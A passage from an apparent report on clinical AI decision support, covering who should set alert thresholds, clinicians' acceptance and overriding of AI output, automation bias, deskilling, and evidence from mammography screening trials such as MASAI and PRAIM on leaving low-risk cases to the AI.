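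Setting a threshold with each patient takes time. An emergency doctor who gets a sepsis alert cannot first explore the patient's attitude to risk. Even without an emergency, a five-minute conversation for each of the 22,673 St. Gallen mammograms would take almost 1,900 hours. *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* recommends working out a threshold for every patient, but says this would be impractical where most people's thresholds fall in the same narrow range, as it expects for cancer biopsies. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Care*, Macri and Roberts (2023) offer clinicians a five-part guide to discussing patients' values, which they had not yet tried in practice. A clinic could save time by having the conversation only when the answer could change the decision. In the ovarian example, that means talking to women whose risk is between roughly 1% and the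 highest threshold a reasonable patient might choose.

If the threshold is set for each patient, two people with the same scan would get different care. That is acceptable if the difference comes from what they want, but it may come from how a question was worded or what a doctor assumes about them. *A regret theory approach* describes a physician who treats a young father of two "aggressively" and an older patient less so. The paper presents this as respect for individual values, but the physician may be deciding whose life matters more. Asking all patients the same questions directly reduces this danger.

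In population screening, a woman who chooses a lower, more sensitive threshold can take a follow-up place from someone else, while one who chooses a higher threshold can free a place. If half of the 10,000 people in the earlier example chose setting A and half chose setting B, the system would flag about 1,400 people, but the service can follow up only 1,000. A screening programme can therefore always let a woman decline a recall, but it cannot promise a lower threshold to everyone who asks.

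Despite these difficulties, Creel and her co-authors have a strong case when a doctor and patient have time to discuss one treatment and the risk estimate is sound. Their case is weak for ward alerts, and in screening it works mainly in one direction. A single shared threshold can still take some account of differing values. *The continuous net benefit* evaluates a model for prescribing statins over a range of thresholds, averaging 12%, because the right threshold varies between people. A programme could do the same to check whether a model works for cautious and relaxed patients alike.

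### Do adjustable systems win trust or improve decisions?

A common argument for adjustable AI is that people are more willing to use a system they can influence. Most of the experiments behind this claim let members of the public change individual predictions rather than giving clinicians control of a threshold.

The best-known experiments are in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), which paid people to predict students' results on a maths test and offered them a statistical model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some participants had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all, while others could adjust them. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea with bicycle rentals. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) let people choose between a model's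 predictions and another person's, after telling them that the two were equally accurate.

| Experiment | Chose the algorithm when it was fixed | Chose it when they could adjust it | What happened to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, maths results (288 people) | 32% | 73–76% | Better |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, airline passengers (1,040 people) | 47% | 75–77% | Somewhat better with small adjustments, no better with ten unlimited changes |
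| Bohlen and colleagues, bicycle rentals (280 people) | 51% | 74% | Better, but worse than the model alone |
| Sele and Chugunova, maths results (292 people) | 66% | 73% | Adjustments made predictions worse |

In every case, people accepted the model more when they could adjust it. Accuracy improved in some cases because more people used a model that was more accurate than they were, not because their changes were good. In Bohlen and colleagues' experiment, the average error was 128 bicycles when people could not adjust the model, 110 when they could adjust it a little, and 100 when they could adjust it freely. The model's own average error was about 80. Of the 280 participants, 68 beat the model, and all but one of those 68 had access to its predictions.

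More worryingly, Sele and Chugunova found that participants were less likely to correct the recommendations with the largest errors, and tended to make smaller changes when they did. Participants also felt more confident in their predictions than people who could not intervene. A hospital that already displays an AI result on every scan has less to gain from higher acceptance, so the quality of the changes matters more there than in these experiments.

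People may accept a model if they have even a little control over it. In another experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, 71% chose the model when they could move its predictions by up to 10 percentiles, and 68% when they could move them by only 2. If clinicians react in the same way, they might accept a narrow range of permitted thresholds as readily as a wide one. Nobody has shown that they do, and a trained radiologist may have relevant knowledge that a student guessing maths results lacks.

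*Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) studied a tool that looks for meeting requests in emails. One design gave users control over the tool's decisions. According to Zając and colleagues, changing the balance of false positives and false negatives significantly altered how users saw the system, even where its accuracy may have stayed the same. Users' satisfaction with a threshold is therefore a poor guide to whether it is medically right. A hospital that offers adjustable thresholds should measure missed cases and false alarms, as well as asking staff whether they like the control.

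### Separate thresholds for groups of patients

Setting a separate threshold for each group of patients is a compromise between one threshold for everyone and one for each patient. Whether group thresholds are fair depends on what they correct.

Separate thresholds can correct for a score that means different things in different groups. In the Ugandan tuberculosis data, older women reached a 2% chance of a positive sputum test only at a much higher score than younger men did. A single threshold would therefore test some older women while leaving some younger men at higher risk untested. Separate thresholds would apply the same standard of risk to everyone. This fits the definition of justice that Macri and Roberts use, which is treating similar cases similarly and dissimilar cases in a way that reflects their differences. The same reasoning supports separate thresholds where the consequences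 differ, for example where a biopsy is more dangerous for frail patients.

Another reason some people want group thresholds is to find the same share of sick people in every group. An invented example shows the drawback. Two groups each contain 1,000 people, 100 of them sick, and the model's probabilities are correct in both. The model has better data on group 1, so it separates sick from healthy people more clearly there.

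| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 people with higher scores | 40% risk, 80 sick | 20% risk, 40 sick |
| 800 people with lower scores | 2.5% risk, 20 sick | 7.5% risk, 60 sick |
| Sensitivity at a 10% threshold | 80% | 40% |

A threshold of 10% treats people with equal risk equally, but it misses 60 sick people in group 2 and 20 in group 1. Members of group 2 have reason to complain that this is unfair. Lowering their threshold to 7.5% would find all 60, but it would also flag everyone in the group and add 740 false alarms, or about 12 for each additional case found. The 10% threshold implied that at most 9 false alarms per case were acceptable. Group 2 would have fewer missed cases but more unneeded tests, whereas better data could reduce both. The lower threshold may still be right where a missed case is deadly and the test is harmless, but that reasoning applies to group 1 as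 well.

Separate thresholds for different groups create their own problems. A woman with a score of 0.7 would pass the 2% mark at age 39 but not at 41, according to the Ugandan figures. Wynants and colleagues object to splitting a continuous measure such as age into two bands because this throws away information. A model that uses exact age and gives a calibrated risk would avoid the jump and need only one threshold. A separate setting for a small group with few positive cases can look like special care while giving its members a less reliable system.

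### Which settings each party is best placed to hold

The manufacturer should keep control of the model and of how it calculates scores. It should also set the outer limits of the threshold, because it can test a range that no hospital could test alone. In return, it must give buyers the results at several points in that range, for different groups of patients and machines, and warn them when an update changes the scoring scale.

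Within those limits, the hospital should set the working threshold for anything that interrupts staff, reorders a queue or uses shared capacity. That includes most alerts and screening recalls, and any separate thresholds for different machines or patient groups. Clinicians and patients should help decide how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one miss, because the hospital's own interests can bias that decision in either direction. Changing a setting can also change who is legally responsible for the result, which is a reason to record who approved the change.

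Individual clinicians are better placed to control what the system shows them than what it flags for everyone. They can view the score, ask to see lower-scoring marks on a difficult image and choose not to follow the output. If its workload varies, a department could let the radiologist in charge switch between two tested settings, such as one for weekdays and one for the hours before a weekend.

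Patients should decide how much risk justifies their own treatment when the risk estimate is calibrated, there is time to discuss it, and their choice doesn't take a treatment place from someone else. They can't usefully set the threshold for a ward alarm, but they can refuse a biopsy that follows a flag, and patients whose risk falls just below the threshold can ask for their estimate.

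## Do clinicians catch the AI's errors when they have the last word?

The system will get some cases wrong no matter who sets the threshold, and hospitals usually rely on clinicians to notice. Letting clinicians override the system makes patients safer only if they override wrong outputs at a higher rate than right ones, and how much higher the rate must be depends on how accurate the AI is.

### The arithmetic of overriding

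Suppose an AI answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture, in 1,000 cases and gets 900 right. Because there are only two possible answers, a clinician who overrides the AI corrects an error if the AI was wrong and creates one if it was right.

| Clinician | Wrong outputs overridden (of 100) | Right outputs overridden (of 900) | Override rate | Right final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
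| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 0% | 900 |
| Selective | 60 | 40 | 10% | 920 |
| Random | 10 | 90 | 10% | 820 |
| Weakly selective | 30 | 45 | 7.5% | 885 |

The weakly selective clinician rejects 30% of the AI's wrong outputs and only 5% of its right ones. The results still get worse, because right outputs are nine times as common, so the clinician rejects more right outputs than wrong ones.

Let a be the share of outputs that are right, w the share of wrong outputs that the clinician overrides, and r the share of right outputs that the clinician overrides. Overriding increases the number of right decisions if:

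w × (1 − a) > r × a, which is the same as w/r > a/(1 − a)

The ratio w/r has to exceed 3 if the AI is right in 75% of cases, 9 if it is right in 90%, and 99 if it is right in 99%. A clinician who improves one AI's results can therefore worsen those of a more accurate AI. The selective clinician in the table rejects 60% of wrong outputs and about 4.4% of right ones. The same clinician would correct 6 errors and create 44 when working with an AI that is right in 990 of 1,000 cases.

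This formula counts all errors equally. If a missed fracture matters more than a false alarm, a hospital can give it more weight, as it would when choosing a threshold. A clinician who mostly adds false alarms may then still be doing some good.

An override rate is easy to collect, but it is the same for the selective clinician and the random one. For example, the share of red alerts that Penda Health's clinical officers rejected can't show whether those alerts were wrong. A hospital has to establish which outputs were wrong and then calculate w and r separately.

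### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes the best-known experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for suspicion of breast cancer, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

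Those figures compare right advice with wrong advice, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done with no advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians' decisions with and without AI. In the study, 259 US clinicians made treatment decisions for hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination. When the AI's prediction about a condition was wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the prediction. They would have got 38% of these decisions wrong anyway, so the AI accounted for about 12 of every 50 errors they made after seeing its prediction.

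Physicians can still be misled by AI errors after training in how to evaluate AI output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the suggestions in three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Their diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the physicians who got unaltered suggestions. These averages cover all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about 23 points. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that about 70% of participants chose to consult the model.

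Harm was less frequent among the pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-eight experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again with AI advice at least two weeks later. They abandoned an initially correct estimate because of wrong advice at a rate of about 7%, within the 6% to 11% range from earlier research in other specialties. Overall, the experts did better with the AI than without it.

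The size of the effect varies with the task and with how researchers measured it. But in all four experiments, some clinicians gave up a judgement they could have got right. These clinicians included experienced specialists and physicians trained to be sceptical.

### Clinicians also reject correct advice

Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays gave too little weight to an AI's output. The AI ranked cases better than 78% of the radiologists did, but seeing its output did not improve the group's accuracy on average, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report. The radiologists also treated the AI's output as independent of their own reading, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), although both came from the same image.

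Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, measured both kinds of mistake in one experiment. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 difficult cases with scans and asked them to type a diagnosis for each. Some worked alone, while others saw advice from GPT-4 as either a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

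| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists followed a right diagnosis | Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five (first item) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges reflect whether GPT-4's explanation was itself correct.)

The radiologists given step-by-step reasoning rejected wrong diagnoses roughly 8 to 12 times as often as right ones. On a yes-or-no question, any ratio above 4 would have been enough to outperform an AI that is right in 80% of cases. GPT-4 alone still outperformed every group of radiologists. A radiologist who rejects a wrong diagnosis has to find the right one among many possibilities. On average, each radiologist in this group rejected about 2.8 of the 4 wrong diagnoses and 1 to 1.5 of the 16 right ones. To match GPT-4, they would have had to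 replace about half of the rejected wrong diagnoses with the correct one, and they evidently did not.

Four wrong cases are too few to reliably estimate how often radiologists catch errors in general. But they do show why a hospital should record what the clinician decided after an override, as well as the override itself.

### AI alone, clinicians alone and both together

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* summarises a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of 106 experiments from medicine and other fields. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies by Liu and colleagues,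 which also found that clinicians working with AI outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

Trials with language models mostly fit this pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 US physicians worked on written cases with or without a language model. Access to the model did not significantly improve their scores, but the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

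In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested whether a better way of working together would close that gap. They programmed a version of GPT-4 to compare its assessment with the physician's, point out disagreements and comment on both. The 70 physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they consulted the AI after writing their own answer, and 85% when they consulted it first. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from either group that used it. In the group that answered first, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the physician saw the AI's assessment and fell in 12. Good collaboration can therefore close most of the gap, but in this trial physicians working with the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

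The most encouraging result comes from a task where the AI performed poorly. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), 228 US critical care physicians decided how much fluid and blood-pressure medication to give in complex sepsis cases. Five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand. Physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time without advice and 56.3% of the time when they saw a single AI recommendation. If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have chosen an optimal treatment only 31.8% of the time.

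Physicians often changed a poor recommendation by one step rather than accepting or dismissing it, for example by giving the suggested drug with a different amount of fluid. These adjusted plans were optimal much more often than plans that differed more from the recommendation. Some physicians said the advice had made them think about the patient again. The gain over unaided physicians could still be due to chance (p = 0.077), so the trial is stronger evidence that physicians can resist poor advice than that poor advice helps them.

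Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes an essay by Emanuel and three co-authors in the medical journal *JAMA*. They argue that once AI alone is reliably better than physicians at a task, having physicians correct its errors will probably make care worse. They acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases and that some recent studies found physicians equal or superior to AI. Two of the four have a commercial interest in medical AI. The override arithmetic supports their argument for any task where clinicians cannot reach the required ratio. It does not show that clinicians can never reach it, and a few obvious errors that every clinician would catch could be enough to reach it with a given system.

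### Why errors get through

Accepting a machine's output too readily is often a matter of degree. When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 40% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has moved halfway towards the AI's estimate, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. Moving halfway is sensible if the two estimates are equally reliable and independent, but it carries half of the AI's error into the final answer. Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the experts' final answers almost as much as their own first estimate did. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less.

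They also set a time limit for half the images. Under time pressure, the pathologists did not abandon correct estimates for wrong advice more often, but the resulting errors were larger because they relied on the AI more. A clinician who is short of time may also skip the work of checking an output. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify.

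In most of these experiments, the AI was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. It was wrong in 30% of Dratsch's main set of mammograms and in half of the cases given to one group of Pakistani physicians. In routine use, a clinician might see a hundred correct outputs before a wrong one, and learn from them that checking is a waste of time. Real-world detection rates could therefore be lower than in the trials. They could also be higher where errors are cruder than the plausible ones researchers write, so a hospital needs to measure its own detection rate.

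Allan Tucker, a professor of AI at Brunel University of London, suggested that clinicians may also find it safer for themselves to agree with an AI than to overrule it and have to defend that decision if something goes wrong. He was commenting on a study of whether doctors who use AI lose the skill they would need to overrule it.

### Loss of skill

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at clinics in Poland that had introduced AI to mark possible polyps on the screen. They examined only procedures that doctors performed without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these procedures before the clinics introduced the AI and in 22.4% afterwards.

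Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London gave several reasons for caution in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. The number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have detected fewer growths because they were tired or hurried. The clinics may also have changed other things at the same time. And three months seemed to him a very short time for doctors with decades of experience to lose a skill. In a published reply to letters, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for trials.

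A prospective trial in Norway has since found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
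| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors were no better or worse after the AI than before it, though three of them performed no more than 25 procedures each in the last phase. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the earlier odds, with a plausible range from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish fall corresponds to about 0.73, just outside that range, but the comparison is rough because the two studies counted different growths. A loss of skill smaller than the Polish one remains possible.

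Training with AI can improve later performance. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, people who had AI help only during training were later 3.2 percentage points more accurate without AI than people who had never had it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI later performed better, but their study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

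The Polish result justifies checking for skill loss but not assuming it. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, suggest that the result instead reflects doctors practising a task less once a tool does it reliably and putting their attention elsewhere. They think this becomes dangerous if nobody keeps the skills needed for when the AI fails or gives misleading results. They recommend scheduled work with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it.

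### Which design measures help

A clinician who commits to an answer before seeing the AI's output should be harder to sway. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgement. But less deference does not always mean better decisions. In Everett and colleagues' study, physicians did no worse overall when they saw the AI's output first, and they scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI was better than the physicians, so deferring to it usually helped. Liu and colleagues' healthcare meta-analysis likewise found that considering the AI's output alongside one's own assessment worked better than having the clinician and the AI handle the case in turn.

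Reading first also leaves a record of what the clinician thought before seeing the AI's answer. Without that record, a hospital cannot tell whether a clinician agreed with the AI or gave in to it. The hospital should also keep the clinician's answer away from the model. Everett and colleagues saw signs that when physicians pasted in their own answers, GPT-4's supposedly independent assessments drifted towards them.

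In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a warning signal about the AI's uncertainty with 72 physicians trained to use AI. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw the model's overall benchmark accuracy, and a traffic light and score for each answer, based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other group (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

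This trial is the best direct evidence for any of the measures here, but it can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the general accuracy figure. The researchers also planted the errors, so other models had a good chance of detecting them. If several models make the same error without it being planted, the light could be green for a wrong answer and make clinicians less careful.

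Jabbour and colleagues tested hiding the AI's wrong predictions and instead showing a message that the model deferred to the clinician. Clinicians' accuracy was 55%, compared with 50% when they saw the wrong predictions and 62% without AI. They failed to give 42% of needed treatments, up from 31% without AI, even though they had confirmed that the message did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Some may have taken the missing prediction to mean that the condition was absent. The experiment used the true diagnoses to decide what to hide, which no real system could do. Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before seemed less affected, but the trial was too small to establish that.

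**Explaining the output.** Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists were 12.2 percentage points more accurate with step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4 than without AI, while a list of five diagnoses gave no clear benefit. Sivaraman and colleagues also found that one recommendation worked better than a list of treatments to avoid, so more options do not necessarily make clinicians more independent. It is less certain that the reasoning helped the radiologists check GPT-4's work, because they followed correct diagnoses just as often when the explanation was wrong. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it gave step-by-step reasoning, and the advantage disappeared in cases where it was equally right or wrong in all three formats.

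None of the trials above tested requiring clinicians to give a reason for an override. A written reason helps the hospital learn why clinicians disagree with the AI, and may discourage careless overrides. But it also gives busy clinicians a reason to agree if they can accept the output with one click and must write a paragraph to reject it. A fairer design would ask for a short reason in a random sample of all decisions, including acceptances.

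**Inserting test cases.** A hospital can mix past cases with known outcomes and wrong AI outputs into a training list, kept apart from live care, and count how many errors clinicians catch, much as the deliberate-error trials did. This measures w directly, and doing the same with right outputs measures r. As with a system's sensitivity, a reliable estimate needs many cases. If one clinician catches 12 of 20 errors, the true rate could be anywhere from 39% to 78%. Test cases also make errors more common, which might keep clinicians alert, but the trials above did not examine whether that alertness carries over to ordinary work.

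### What clinicians contribute besides catching errors

Many doctors would object that this comparison is too narrow. A clinician examines the patient, knows what happened last week, explains the options, obtains consent and answers for the result. A written case gives the AI information that a clinician would have had to gather. The Danish-Kenyan radiologist who judged a correctly marked pneumothorax to be less urgent was not correcting an error in the image reading.

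The objection is strong where the AI lacks information that the clinician has, but weaker where the AI can collect that information itself. Emanuel and his co-authors cite a study of 159 simulated consultations in which physicians judged history-taking favourably in 85% of cases for Google's AMIE system and 50% for human physicians. However, actors played the patients, and they are easier to interview than many real patients. AMIE also could not physically examine them.

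Some evidence suggests that clinicians add value when they explain a situation to patients and families. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* compared explanations for end-of-life decisions in intensive care, which thirty health professionals rated for medical validity. An estimated 85.4% of AI drafts revised by physicians scored at least 4, compared with 64.6% of explanations written by physicians alone and 53.3% of those written by AI alone. The study used written scenarios at one hospital and doesn't show whether families understood more or made choices that suited them better.

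There is even less evidence for accountability. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between 2015 and 2025, found that researchers often discussed accountability and patient safety but rarely tested either. Making a clinician responsible for the final decision gives them a reason to check the output and gives the patient somebody to question, but it does not provide the time or information needed to recognise a wrong answer. Consent and explanation also do not require the clinician to decide the diagnosis again. A doctor can discuss treatment with a patient, and stop it if the patient refuses, without changing the AI's diagnosis from the scan.

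## Which decisions can be left to the AI, and under what conditions?

If clinicians add little to some of the AI's decisions, a hospital could stop asking them to review those decisions and give them more time for the rest. The hospital needs a rule for choosing which decisions clinicians review. The usual rule is deferral, in which the system decides the cases it classifies as clear and passes the others to a clinician.

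### Two thresholds with a clinician between them

A deferral rule needs two thresholds. Below the lower one, the system decides that the case is normal. Above the upper one, it may decide that the patient needs a test or treatment. A clinician decides everything in between. Pauker and Kassirer's rule for ordering tests also has two thresholds, with a test between them instead of a clinician's review.

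Lowering the lower threshold widens the middle band, so clinicians read more cases and fewer sick people go home without a clinician reading theirs. But the number of extra readings needed to find each additional sick person rises quickly, because the added patients are less and less likely to be sick. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report Swedish data that show this pattern in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*. Among 30,464 mammograms that an AI scored from 1 to 7 on a scale of 1 to 10, radiologists found 6 cancers. They found 30 among 6,351 mammograms with scores of 8 or 9, and 208 among 2,875 with a score of 10.

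The next table shows the results of applying four reading rules to these mammograms. It leaves out consensus meetings and the 306 images that the AI could not score.

| Reading rule | Readings by radiologists | Known cancers that nobody would read |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists read everything | 79,380 | 0 of 244 |
| One reads scores 1–9, two read score 10 | 42,565 | 0 |
| Nobody reads 1–7, one reads 8–9, two read 10 | 12,101 | 6 |
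| Nobody reads 1–9, two read 10 | 5,750 | 36 |

Widening the band from score 10 alone to scores 8 to 10 takes 212 readings for each additional cancer found, and widening it again to all scores takes about 5,100. At 50 mammograms an hour, the speed that Lång and colleagues assume, a radiologist would spend about 4 hours per additional cancer in the first step and about 100 hours in the second. A programme with enough radiologists may still want to spend the 100 hours, but one with too few could probably find more cancers by using the time differently, for instance to screen more women.

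The count of six cancers is a minimum, because it includes only those that a radiologist found while knowing that the AI had given the image a low score.

Automatic recall above an upper threshold is harder to justify. In the trial, the 490 mammograms with the highest scores were marked, and radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled 189, of whom 136 had cancer. Automatic recall would have brought in the other 301 women and raised false alarms in the whole AI group by about half. Some of those 301 may turn out to have had cancer, but in this programme radiologists' work was far more useful for the highest scores than for the lowest.

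### MASAI: the score decides how many radiologists read

The numbers above come from MASAI, the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening. It did not leave any decision to the AI alone. In the AI group, one radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every image without AI, which is standard in much of Europe.

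Radiologists in the AI group saw the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, they could also see marks on suspicious areas after first reading the image without them. Showing the score invites automation bias, and the researchers did this on purpose. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew a case was low-risk and to miss less when they knew it was high-risk.

The first results covered 80,033 women. Lång and colleagues had set a safety limit that allowed them to stop the trial if fewer than 3 cancers were found per 1,000 women.

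| First 80,033 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Women recalled | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Readings, including consensus meetings | 46,345 | 83,231 |

The AI group needed 44.3% fewer readings. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that detection rates in the full trial were 6.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.0 per 1,000 in the comparison group.

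Some cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, so finding more of them does not prove that screening is better. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 105,915 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. They report 82 interval cancers in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women) and 93 in the control group (1.76 per 1,000). Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

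ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents this as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the trial does not establish a reduction. It does show that reading most mammograms once instead of twice did not increase interval cancers by more than the 20% that the researchers had set as their limit, though the margin was thin.

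The AI group had roughly 75 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers would not have surfaced within two years. The next screening round would probably have caught some of them at a later stage, and others may never have needed treatment. The count of interval cancers doesn't show how many fall into each group. Every cancer found at screening raises the measured sensitivity, even one that would never have done harm, so part of the rise to 80.5% could be due to overdiagnosis.

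All the reading took place at one Swedish unit, with one make of machine. Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years of experience, and only those with more than two years were allowed to read alone.

How mammograms are distributed across the score bands also depends on where the software is used and on its version. The manufacturer calibrated the scores to put about a tenth of mammograms at each level, and so about 70% at 1 to 7, but the share in MASAI was 76%. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* reports that, in Norwegian screening data, 87.1% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10 with the version MASAI used and 93.5% with a newer one. Updating the software while keeping the same rule for score 10 therefore changes who gets a second reader.

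### PRAIM: a "normal" tag and a safety net

The German study PRAIM, which followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites, tested a product with both thresholds (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection*). The software tagged mammograms below the lower threshold as normal. If a radiologist called a mammogram above the upper threshold unsuspicious, the software showed an alert with the suspicious area marked, which the team calls the safety net. It gave no tag or alert for the cases in between. The team had set the thresholds on older German data so that about 60% of images would get the normal tag and 1.5% would trigger the alert.

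Radiologists still read every image and could choose case by case whether to use the AI software. After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%), at 6.7 per 1,000 women compared with 5.7 without it. The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without.

Those figures depend heavily on the statistical adjustment. Some radiologists used the AI software for images tagged as normal and then switched to their old software for the rest, so the two groups contained different kinds of cases. Without adjustment, detection was 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, and recalls were 44.5 and 38.4. The finding that AI did not increase recalls therefore depends entirely on the statistical model. Eisemann and colleagues checked the model in several ways and the results held, but a randomised trial would not have needed this adjustment. They have not yet reported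 their follow-up on interval cancers.

What happened inside each band is more informative for deciding where clinicians are needed.

- The safety net showed 2,233 alerts in the AI group. Radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 cases, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancers. Nobody knows yet how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were also right.
- Radiologists in the AI group recalled 1,905 of the 154,891 women whose images had the normal tag, and 20 of these women had cancer. That is 94 false alarms for each cancer found, compared with about 6 in the AI group as a whole.

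Radiologists reading the tagged images did catch errors, but this added many recalls and took a lot of time. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read these images, the reading workload would have been 56.7% lower and recalls 15.0% lower than with ordinary double reading, while detection would still have been 16.7% higher.

The 20 cancers should be interpreted cautiously, because radiologists in the control group found cancer at nearly twice that rate, with 25 cancers among 107,164 images that the AI had rated normal. The difference may be due to chance, or to radiologists switching software for difficult cases. But radiologists also spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged image and 30 seconds on an untagged one, so some may have trusted the tag and looked less carefully. If this is common, a programme that pays radiologists to read the low band doesn't get the full protection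 of a human reading.

### Mammograms that nobody reads

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis for breast* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026), a trial in Córdoba, Spain, compared two reading strategies on the same 31,301 women. In one, two radiologists read each examination without AI. In the other, the AI classified examinations it scored from 1 to 7 as normal with no human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Every woman's examination went through both strategies, so no woman depended on the AI alone.

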